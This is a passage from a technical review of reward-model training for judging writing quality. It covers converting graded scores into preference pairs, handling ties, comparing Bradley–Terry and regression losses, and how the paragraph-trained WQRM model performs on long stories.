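A minimum gap also affects test accuracy. If 24% of the labels in a test set are reversed, even a perfect judge of quality would score only 76%. Removing close pairs raises accuracy both because fewer of the remaining labels are reversed and because the remaining pairs are easier to judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a language model's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on the gap between the texts. Reporting accuracy separately for small and large gaps is therefore more informative than reporting a single figure.

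### When people score and compare the same texts

A converted label can differ from a direct comparison because of random error, but people may also care about different things when they score one text than when they compare two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, that averaged just under 50 words. One group of 13 online workers scored each answer from 1 to 7. A different group of 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call them equal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also did both tasks, on about 42,000 pairs.

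The researchers converted the scores into preferences and checked them against the comparisons. The two disagreed for 59.4% of pairs when people judged and 58% when GPT-3.5 did. (These figures follow the paper's table of results; its introduction swaps them.) Most of the disagreements involved ties.

| Scores and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
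| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| A tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |

In 27.5% of the human pairs, the two answers' scores tied but the people comparing them preferred one, so converting the scores would lose a usable pair. In another 17.5%, the scores differed but the people comparing the answers called them equal, so the conversion would add a preference they didn't have.

A conversion would keep only the 59% of pairs where the human scores differed. For these pairs, the people who compared the answers agreed with the converted label 46% of the time, saw no difference 30% of the time, and preferred the other answer 24% of the time. Reversals are therefore more common among the kept pairs than the 14.2% in the table suggests.

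Much of this disagreement seems to come from ordinary differences between people, which would have appeared even if everyone had made comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, the scores and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because the scores and comparisons behind the second each combined three people's judgements, which should raise agreement.

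GPT-3.5's scores and comparisons disagreed partly because it gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57.4% of its pairs tied on score. The researchers also recorded a comparison as a tie whenever GPT-3.5's choice changed after they swapped the order of the answers. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores and comparisons still disagreed for 50% of pairs.

A minimum score gap would remove only some of the reversals. The average gap was 1.58 points where people's scores and comparisons favored the same answer, and 1.28 where they favored different answers. Even a strict minimum would keep one reversed pair, whose prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Scorers gave one answer 4, 4 and 5, and gave the other 2, 1 and 2 for breaking the rules. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the low-scoring one, and one of them called the other "kind of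 boring".

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with an older OpenAI model's answers, the picks of the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, and those of the model trained on scores won 39.2%. Without any selection, the answers won 33.9% of the time. When people scored the answers instead, the two reward models did about equally well.

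In a further experiment, they converted the scores into pairs before training, so that both reward models learnt from data in the same format. GPT-3.5 then judged the chosen answers. When it compared answers, the model trained on real comparisons won 47.3% of the time and the model trained on converted scores won 45%. When it scored them, the figures were 42% and 46%. With only 553 prompts, differences of this size could partly be due to chance. But the results suggest that scores converted into preferences still reflect what annotators value when they score.

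### Scores from people who saw both texts

Wang and colleagues found a much closer match between scores and preferences in the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators scored each of two chatbot answers to a prompt for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call them equal. The gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference.

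When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale can't record small differences, and converting the scores into pairs would lose all of these preferences.

The correlation can't be compared directly with Bansal and colleagues' disagreement rate, but other figures in the paper allow a rough comparison. About 27% of the pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and 45.5% of those, or about 12% of all pairs, still had a preference. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the scores differed but the combined preference was neutral. In total, about 20% of pairs were tied on one measure but not the other, compared with 45% for the people in Bansal and colleagues' study.

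One likely reason is that the same annotators made both judgements, one straight after the other, with both answers in front of them. Someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 will probably prefer the one they scored 4. The scores may also have been partly comparative, because annotators could adjust one score in light of the other answer.

An extra experiment by Bansal and colleagues supports this explanation. They collected scores for answers shown in pairs and compared them with the scores for answers shown separately. After conversion to preferences, the two sets disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing another answer may therefore change the scores considerably. But the researchers didn't collect a second set of separate scores, so some of the disagreement may be what any repeat of the scoring would produce.

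Wang and colleagues' data cleaning also explains part of the difference. For each pair of answers, they kept the three most similar of up to five preferences, and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. No experiment has separated the effects of cleaning the data, using the same annotators, and showing the texts together. A helpful experiment would have the same people score essays separately and then compare them some weeks later.

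Until then, a team should find out how annotators produced its scores. If annotators saw one text at a time, Bansal and colleagues' results are the better guide to how well a conversion will work. If they scored competing texts side by side, the converted labels should be closer to real preferences.

The guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter answer if they considered two answers tied in every other way. Some of the 45.5% may therefore reflect that rule instead of a difference in quality between answers with equal scores. A team that asks people to break ties between essays should avoid such a rule, or the reward model may learn to score shorter essays higher.

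Wang and colleagues report that scores converted into preference pairs were "comparatively lackluster" for training reward models in their early experiments, but the gap was under one percentage point in a later test.

### Ties in scores from language models

Ties are especially common when a language model gives the scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. When it compared the same answers directly, only 3.9% were ties.

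GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers that it had scored equally. In 3,662 pairs, its scores tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it almost always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. So a team whose scores come from a language model can recover many of the pairs lost to ties by asking the model to compare the tied texts.

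Some of the new winners will be arbitrary, though. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on answers that they scored almost equally. When asked to compare these answers, the models still picked winners, but the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. It is safer to ask several times, with the texts in both orders, and keep only the pairs with a stable winner.

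Too few distinct scores can also be a problem on shorter scales. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored answers from 1 to 5, and the answer that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls this kind of conflict between a model's scores and direct comparisons "score-comparison inconsistency", a useful search term for later work.

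### Two conversions from people's ratings

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model at DeepMind on ratings converted into preference pairs. Small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted short statements that the whole group might accept. Each person rated their agreement with six of these from 1 to 7, which makes 15 pairs per person for each question. Because the researchers compared only ratings from the same person, they didn't need to correct for severity.

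The researchers also checked reliability by having everyone rate each statement twice, and removed the people whose ratings changed too much, about a third of the participants. They then dropped every pair with a gap of 1 point or less. This made training faster and the model more accurate than dropping only ties did, even when the test pairs included small gaps. On a 1-to-10 scale, the equivalent rule would drop gaps of 1.5 or less, leaving three of the seven pairs in the worked example.

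This left 10,434 pairs over two rounds of data collection. Bakker and colleagues split the data by question and held back some entire topics for testing. They stopped training before using every pair once because the model was already beginning to overfit, or learn details of the training data that don't carry over to new texts. Each statement appeared in several pairs, so the model had already been trained on most statements more than once. The ratings measured agreement with a political position, so the experiment supports the conversion method but provides little evidence about judging prose.

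Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used a similar method on scientists' ratings of research ideas. Each scientist rated five AI-written ideas based on one of their own papers, and the researchers paired only ideas rated by the same scientist. They trained the reward model to score two ideas further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. From the test set, they removed ties and any pair whose result followed from two other pairs. For example, if a scientist rated idea A above B and B above C, they left out the pair of A and C.

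In 69% of biology pairs, the reward model chose the idea that the scientist had rated more novel. The best of three leading general reward models did so in only 49% of pairs across all fields. As a rough comparison, Bao and colleagues found that peer reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

### Story pairs from Reddit upvotes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to creative writing. They used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Unlike a graded score, an upvote count has no fixed meaning, but it can show which of two stories readers preferred.

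The researchers kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and at least 50 words, up to 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). They required the difference between two paired stories to be at least a quarter of the winner's upvotes. A story therefore needed at least 14 upvotes to beat one with 10.

Posting time distorts upvotes, much as a lenient marker distorts scores, because earlier stories have longer to collect them. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, so that it had collected more votes in less time.

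Length was another problem, since the longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length, then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often in each group. For example, if the lengths in one group differed by about 200 words, and the longer story won 60 pairs and the shorter story won 40, they would have removed 20 of the 60. This kept pairs with large differences in length, but length no longer predicted the winner.

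The final training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, so each story appears in fewer than two pairs on average. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and the stories average 550 words. Fein and colleagues trained on stories from before 2023 and tested on later ones, which made it less likely that the language models had already seen the test stories in their original training.

The two best models trained on these pairs chose the story with more upvotes 78% of the time. One was a sequence classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other was a generative model that named the winner without explaining its choice. Training generative models to reason before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%. The best language model not trained on the pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Newer models may do better, since those tested without this training date from 2025 or earlier.

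To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small Llama models on less carefully selected pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting time, and at 70% with that rule but without the balancing for length. Both results were worse than with the full set of filters, even though the less filtered sets were at least nine times as large. The model trained without length balancing usually chose the longer story, which could not improve its accuracy on the test because longer and shorter stories won equally often there.

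Upvotes also depend on humour, fashion and the author's reputation. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they noticed that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. A reward model that learns these tastes may be useful for short fiction but misleading for argumentative essays.

A test on new stories gave a weaker result than the 78%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Even between these extremes, the 46 people who compared the stories preferred the one the model had picked as best only 56.4% of the time.

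The model did even worse on most of the pairs that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected, many of which compare edited versions of AI-written text. Its accuracy was 67% on one of their five test sets and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would get 50%.

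## Training on scores, on pairs, or on both

The choice of training loss, which separates score-trained models from pair-trained ones, also determines what a model's output means.

### Four losses for one pair

Suppose markers gave essay A an 8 and essay B a 6, and rated A "better" than B on a scale of slightly better, better and much better. A model in training gives A a 7 and B a 6, so it ranks the essays correctly but the gap between its scores is too small.

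The usual loss for a score-trained model is squared error, which is the square of the difference between the model's score and the markers' score. Here the errors are −1 and 0, so the average squared error is 0.5. Each essay contributes separately, so this loss can be calculated without pairs.

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the fact that A won, not the scores of 8 and 6. The model's gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that chance, −ln(0.73) = 0.31. The loss approaches zero as the model's gap in A's favour grows.

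The margin version also uses the strength of the preference, counting "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. It subtracts this number from the model's gap before applying the formula. For a pair labelled "better", the gap of 1 becomes −1, and the loss rises to 1.31 even though the model ranks the two texts correctly.

Wang and colleagues introduced a weighted version of the Bradley–Terry loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. This version multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference, which is 2 here, so the loss is 2 × 0.31 = 0.63. This has the same effect as including the pair twice in the training data.

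The table gives all four losses for several scores that the model might return.

| Model's scores for A and B | Squared error | Bradley–Terry | With margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 7 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| 3 and 1 | 25 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 12 and 4 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 6 and 7 | 2.5 | 1.31 | 3.05 | 2.63 |

Scores of 3 and 1 are far too low, but all three pair losses are as small for them as for 8 and 6, because their gap is the same as the markers'. Scores of 12 and 4 do even better on the pair losses, although 12 isn't on the scale. Squared error, however, is ten times smaller for 6 and 7, which are in the wrong order, than for 3 and 1, which are in the right order.

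The margin and weighted versions differ most when annotators have a strong preference. If annotators call A "much better" and the model scores A higher by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model scores B higher by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15. Wang and colleagues argue that a high margin loss on a correctly ordered pair can push the model away from a correct prediction. They also expect labelling mistakes to do less harm in the weighted version, because annotators make fewer mistakes when one text is much better.

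### A comparison on matched data

Most studies that compare these losses also vary the texts or the annotators. Wang and colleagues avoided this because their annotators had both scored and compared the same chatbot answers. They trained each reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench, 2,985 tasks that each require picking the better of two responses. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories. One of them, Chat-Hard, mostly requires telling a great answer from a good one.

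| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regression and the weighted version are only 0.3 points apart. With about 3,000 tasks, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, so this difference means little. The widest gap in the overall column is only 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues also tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on RewardBench, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

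They conclude that the format of the data matters little if the training uses everything the annotators recorded. Plain Bradley–Terry, which discards the strength of each preference, did worse. Data cleaning mattered about as much as the loss. When they kept the pairs that annotators disagreed about and used every annotation, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.3.

The gain from combining the formats seems to come from the extra information in the preferences. When Wang and colleagues followed regression with weighted training on pairs converted from the original scores, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. The order of training also matters. Starting with pairs and finishing with regression gave 92.2, possibly because the regression stage began with very large errors. The pair-trained model's outputs ranged from about −35 to 5, while the helpfulness scores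 ranged from 0 to 4.

RewardBench consists mainly of short chatbot responses, including code, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The results are a reason to try regression first and pairs second, but they don't show which loss is best for 2,000-word essays. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained score, pair and combined versions of their own model, which is a closer test for prose.

Pair training also needs fewer passes over the data. Wang and colleagues trained their regression models for two passes, but their Bradley–Terry models began to overfit after one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found one pass best for a 72-billion-parameter model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

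### Comparing scores across prompts

Training on same-prompt pairs doesn't fix how a model's scores compare across prompts. A team that uses a pair-trained model to pick the best 30% of essays written for hundreds of prompts can therefore pick too many from prompts whose scores all run high.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows why regression can help. The squared error for a group of answers to one prompt splits into two parts, one for the differences between the answers and one for their average. In the earlier example, scores of 3 and 1 differ by the right amount, but their average is 2 instead of 7, which accounts for the whole error of 25. Scores of 6 and 7 average 6.5, which contributes only 0.25, while the wrong difference contributes 2.25. Losses based on same-prompt pairs leave out the part for the average.

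To test whether that part matters, they trained small Qwen models on groups of four chatbot answers, which people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. One version learnt the average rating for each prompt and the differences between its answers' ratings, while another learnt only the differences. The researchers then pooled the answers to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% that each version scored highest. With the larger model, the answers kept by the first version had ratings 0.118 points higher on average than those kept by the second. But the version trained only on differences was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, with a pairwise accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%.

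The researchers also compared regression directly with Bradley–Terry, using the scores behind HelpSteer2-Preference. The answers that the larger regression model selected across prompts were rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley–Terry model selected.

Scores from pair-trained models can still carry useful information about differences between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted the scores of six existing reward models, three of them pair-trained, by subtracting each model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, and the largest drop, 0.33 points, was for a pair-trained one. If the differences between prompts had been meaningless, the adjustment should have improved the selection. Users still need to check whether a pair-trained model's scores are useful across prompts, because the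 training loss doesn't enforce a common scale.

A prompt's average score can also mislead, for example if one harsh marker scored all of its essays. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a loss that avoids this by training the model to predict the difference between two scores. For the essays with an 8 and a 6, the target is 2, so a model that returns 3 and 1 has no error. They prove that this removes any distortion that affects all the answers to a prompt equally. When there is no such distortion, ordinary regression can be more accurate.

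In their experiment, simple models learnt from the scores of three existing reward models to choose among a language model's answers to 800 prompts. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, the models that learnt from differences chose better on new prompts for all three sets of scores. With 512 answers per prompt, their shortfall from the best available answer was 10% to 24% smaller. An exam board may have hundreds of essays on one question, but a team with four drafts per prompt has far too few to count on this advantage.

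### Pairs from different prompts

Another option is to pair texts written for different prompts, which gives the model information about how prompts compare. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found that such pairs can improve a reward model even when the model is only used to compare answers to the same prompt.

The researchers generated answers with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, with random errors that were more common when two answers were close in quality. They trained new reward models on 40,000 pairs, used them to choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and scored the chosen answers with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Training on pairs of answers to different prompts generally led to better choices than training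 on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

This is probably because one language model's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make more mistakes. To check this, Sun and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairs from different prompts helped greatly. When they paired the best answer with the worst, pairs from different prompts lost most of their advantage.

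The simulated annotator could compare any two texts because it scored each one. A person may find it much harder to say whether an essay on war poetry is better than one on public libraries, and the experiment didn't test this.

Teams with graded scores can make such pairs without asking anyone to compare the essays. The worked example in the previous section left out eight pairs because they mixed prompts A and B. If markers applied the same standard to both prompts, the model can learn from those pairs how the two sets of essays compare. The pairs would train the model to undervalue essays on one prompt if that prompt had harsher markers.

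### Keeping degrees of preference

Ordinal feedback records how strongly an annotator prefers one text to another, using ordered labels such as "slightly better" and "the same". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) convert each label into the share of people who would prefer the first text. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that text, and they count "the same" as 50%.

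The loss is then a weighted average of the Bradley–Terry loss for a win by A and the loss for a win by B. With a label of 75%, it is 0.69 when the model scores the essays equally, falls to 0.56 at a score gap of 1.1, and rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3. Training therefore pushes the model toward a moderate gap. The weighted loss from *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives slight preferences less weight, but it still falls as the gap grows.

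Liu, Pan and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |

On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the five-level labels improved accuracy by less than half a point. The larger gains on RewardBench suggest that finer labels may help most when the test texts differ from the training texts, as when a model moves from paragraphs to essays. But the labels came from a larger reward model, and the researchers made the labels match that model's estimated percentages on average. Real annotators who choose "slightly better" may not have 75% in mind. A project with several annotators per pair can use their votes instead, turning three votes out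 of four for A into a label of 75%.

Ties are useful in moderation. In a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged. When half the pairs were ties, both models did slightly worse than with no ties. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit every label by giving all texts the same score.

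### Learning to score single texts from pairs

Preference pairs can also train a generative reward model to score one text at a time. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that reads one response, writes criteria suited to the task, and gives a score. During training, the model scores each response in a pair several times. It earns a reward each time it scores the preferred response above the rejected response's average, or the rejected response below the preferred response's average.

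Suppose the model gives the preferred essay 8, 7 and 5, an average of 6.7, and gives the other essay 6, 6 and 7, an average of 6.3. The preferred essay's 8 and 7 get a reward because they are above 6.3, and the other essay's two 6s get one because they are below 6.7. The preferred essay's 5 and the other essay's 7 get nothing. Reinforcement learning then makes judgements like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is slightly larger when the margin is more than 2 points. When the researchers gave every correct judgement the same reward, their 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed late in training.

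Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with Bradley–Terry models trained from the same Qwen3 models on the same data. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers to make the better one harder to identify.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion parameters | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8 billion | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14 billion | 89.9 | 70.9 |
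| PaTaRM, 14 billion | 87.2 | 80.3 |

PaTaRM also did better in 18 of 20 comparisons that used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers. Its advantage was often small when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and larger when a weaker model did. PaTaRM writes criteria and reasons before scoring, while the Bradley–Terry models return a number directly, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the training method.

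The preference pairs don't fix the meaning of PaTaRM's scores, even though those scores look like graded ones. PaTaRM's main reward depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 1 to all of them would leave that reward unchanged. The meaning of a 7 therefore depends on the scoring instructions and on what the model learnt before this stage.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this gap by labelling the texts in preference pairs as good, normal or bad. Its model gives each text a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. If the preferred text is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8, and the other is equally likely to be a 6 or a 7, the preferred text has a 75% chance of the higher rating and a 25% chance of a tie. Training raises the preferred text's chance of the higher rating, while the quality labels shift each text's probabilities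 towards the right part of the scale. Adding these labels changed average accuracy on four test sets by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the model's size. The labels let a user set a minimum acceptable score, and they cost much less to collect than a full set of graded scores.

### Choosing a training method

The choice depends on the judgements a team already has and on whether it needs an absolute score or only an ordering.

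| Judgements available | To order drafts for one prompt | To give an absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | Regression; also try score differences if each prompt has many texts | Regression |
| Preference pairs | Bradley–Terry, using strengths or vote shares if available | Collect scores or quality labels for some of the texts |
| Both | Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | Regression, kept as a separate model |

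A team with both scores and preference pairs should keep the regression model, because further training on pairs can destroy its scale. Wang and colleagues' final model began as a regression model with scores from 0 to 4, but it gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. The final model can still choose between two drafts, but a student who wants to know whether an essay is good needs the regression model's score.

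## Scoring a whole essay with a model trained on paragraphs

A model trained on scored paragraphs will also return a score for a 2,000-word essay, and that score will look normal whether or not it is meaningful. The Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, is a useful case because Chakrabarty and colleagues trained versions on scores and on preference pairs from the same paragraphs, then tested both on long stories.

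### How WQRM scores and compares texts

WQRM was trained on 1,000 pairs of 150- to 400-word paragraphs. Each pair contains an AI-written original and a version edited by a trained writer. In one published example, the editing raised the quality score from 3.3 to 7.0.

Each pair has two graded scores and one preference, so the researchers could train a score version, a pair version and a combined version of the model. For pair training, they included each pair in both orders so that the model couldn't use a paragraph's position to predict the preference. The score and pair versions each had 2,000 training examples, and the combined version had 4,000.

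The most accurate versions use ModernBERT-Large, a language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Many sequence classifiers base their score on the last token's representation, but WQRM pools the representations of all the tokens into one list of numbers. A learnt layer turns that list into a single raw value, z, and an S-shaped curve squeezes z into the 1-to-10 range. The natural formula for such a curve is:

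score = 1 + 9 / (1 + exp(−z))

Raw values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 5.5, 7.6, 8.9 and 9.6. Because the model can never return an impossible score such as 14, no such score can warn us that a text is unlike the training data. The curve keeps texts in the same order but shrinks the gaps near the ends of the scale. A raw difference of 1 becomes about 2.1 points in the middle and 0.6 points near the top.

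The score-trained version chooses between two essays by scoring each separately and comparing the scores, and the program breaks ties at random. In a later trial, professional writers agreed with WQRM more often when the two scores were further apart.

The pair-trained version takes both texts as a single input, with a marker between them, and produces a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each. It chooses between the texts using the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, and never gives either text a score.

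### Results on short and long texts

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the three versions on five sets of pairs. The table shows how often each version picked the better text.

| Test set | Words per text | Pairs | Combined | Score-trained | Pair-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (published authors and AI imitations) | 200–400 | 560 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| LAMP-test (AI drafts and edited versions) | 200–400 | 603 | 72.6% | 76.1% | 71.2% |
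| Style Mimic (published authors and student imitators) | 200–400 | 150 | 67.3% | 59.3% | 67.0% |
| Art or Artifice (short stories) | 1,000–2,400 | 72 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| LM Arena (chatbot responses) | up to 2,500 | 1,959 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 46.8% |
| Mean of the five sets | | | 74.3% | 73.4% | 67.7% |

The benchmark lists twice as many pairs for the first four sets, including 144 for the long stories, because it counts each pair once in each order. In Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, the researchers counted the published author's paragraph as better without having anyone compare the two texts.

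The headline figure of 74.3% gives all five sets equal weight, so the long stories make up a fifth of the final score despite being only 3% of the benchmark's judgements. If every judgement counted equally, the combined version would get about 70%. The long stories account for about four-fifths of the gap in mean score between the combined and pair-trained versions.

The 51% on LM Arena is no better than guessing, since random guesses on 1,959 pairs could easily score 2 points above or below 50%. These pairs come from a website where the public chooses between two chatbots' responses, here to requests for creative writing. The benchmark doesn't break the results down by length, so the low score may not be due to the long responses. The public may also value different things from the trained writers whose edits WQRM learned from. All the models scored low on this set, and the best, OpenAI's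 o3 from 2025, reached only 59.6%.

The long stories come from an earlier project, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023). For each of 12 *New Yorker* stories, three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) each wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of its plot. The drafts tended to be 20% to 50% too short, so the researchers had the models expand each one until it was within 200 words of the original. Three experts, such as creative writing teachers and literary agents, then ranked the four stories in each group.

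Because the stories were matched for length, a model couldn't do well here just by choosing the longer one. The texts are 1,500 to 3,000 words long according to the benchmark, but *Art or Artifice?* gives a range of 1,000 to 2,400 for the *New Yorker* stories and an average of 1,400 for the whole set. Even at 1,400 words, the average story is 3.5 times as long as WQRM's longest training paragraphs.

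The score-trained version got 58 of the 72 pairs right, an accuracy of 80.6%. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 88% for this version and about 43% to 65% for the pair-trained version, whose accuracy was 54.2%. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only 12 groups and each story appears in three pairs. A single group accounts for more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gap between the two versions.

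### Why the pair-trained version failed on long stories

The pair-trained version did about as well as the combined one on short texts and beat the score-trained version by nearly 8 points on Style Mimic. So it could compare two independently written paragraphs, but not two long stories.

The model has to take both stories in one input, so they may have exceeded its length limit. The input lengths below are estimates based on OpenAI's rate of 100 tokens per 75 words.

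| Texts | Score-trained version (one text) | Pair-trained version (two texts) |
|---|---|---|
| 400-word training paragraphs | 530 tokens | 1,070 tokens |
| 1,400-word stories | 1,870 tokens | 3,730 tokens |
| 2,400-word stories | 3,200 tokens | 6,400 tokens |

Language models have a maximum input length, and developers often set a lower limit to save memory. Software commonly truncates longer texts, cutting off whatever doesn't fit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the score-trained version could read an average story in full, but the pair-trained version would read only the first story and about 130 words of the second.

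Such a model might always favour the first text or always favour the second. The benchmark includes both orders of each pair, so either bias would give an accuracy of exactly 50%, close to the observed 54.2%.

Truncation is only a possibility, though. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't give an input limit or mention truncation in the main text or the appendix. ModernBERT's developers designed it for long inputs, and every pair would probably fit within a limit of 8,192 tokens. Even with a limit of 2,048 tokens, some software would trim the longer text first and leave about 770 words of each story, which should be plenty to judge by.

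The score-trained version's 80.6% is uncertain for the same reason. If the limit was 512 tokens, the model received only about the first 380 words of each story, and the opening of a *New Yorker* story may be enough to distinguish it from GPT-3.5's attempt. Scoring the openings alone would show how much the rest of the text contributed, but the researchers don't report that test.

Another possible cause is the cosine similarity, which is the same whichever text comes first. If the model processed the two texts separately, it could therefore never do better than 50%. The model has to process them together and adjust both lists of numbers to record which position holds the better text. A model that learnt to do this on inputs of about 1,000 tokens may not manage it on inputs of 3,700.

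Neither explanation is a general argument against training on pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same paragraphs. When trained on pairs alone, it got 45.1% on the long stories. When the pairs came with written explanations of each preference, it got 80.5%, as good as the best WQRM, although it had no explanations during the test. The Llama model trained on scores got exactly 50%. The best result, 85.4%, came from o3, which had no special training on these paragraphs.

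The 26-point gap is therefore a result for two particular ModernBERT models. A team using a similar pair-trained model can check for position bias by submitting each pair of essays in both orders.

### Good writing or human writing?

In WQRM's training pairs, the worse paragraph is always unedited machine writing. A model could therefore learn to penalise typical features of AI prose, which is useful but isn't the same as judging quality.

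Using only Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, Chakrabarty and colleagues treated the text rated more human as the better one. This rule scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, where every pair contains a human author's text and an AI imitation, and 72.6% on the long stories.

Each group of four stories makes six pairs, and three of them include the *New Yorker* story. Half of the 72 pairs therefore compare human and AI writing. The benchmark's appendix gives the share as a quarter, which doesn't fit this design. A perfect AI detector that chose at random on the other half would score about 75%, and Pangram came close.

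WQRM got 58 pairs right, and at most 36 of those compared a human story with an AI one. So it got at least 22 of the 36 AI-only pairs right, or 61%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval around 61% runs from about 45% to 75%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If WQRM got any of the human-AI pairs wrong, it got more than 22 of the AI-only pairs right, but Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report the two kinds of pair separately.

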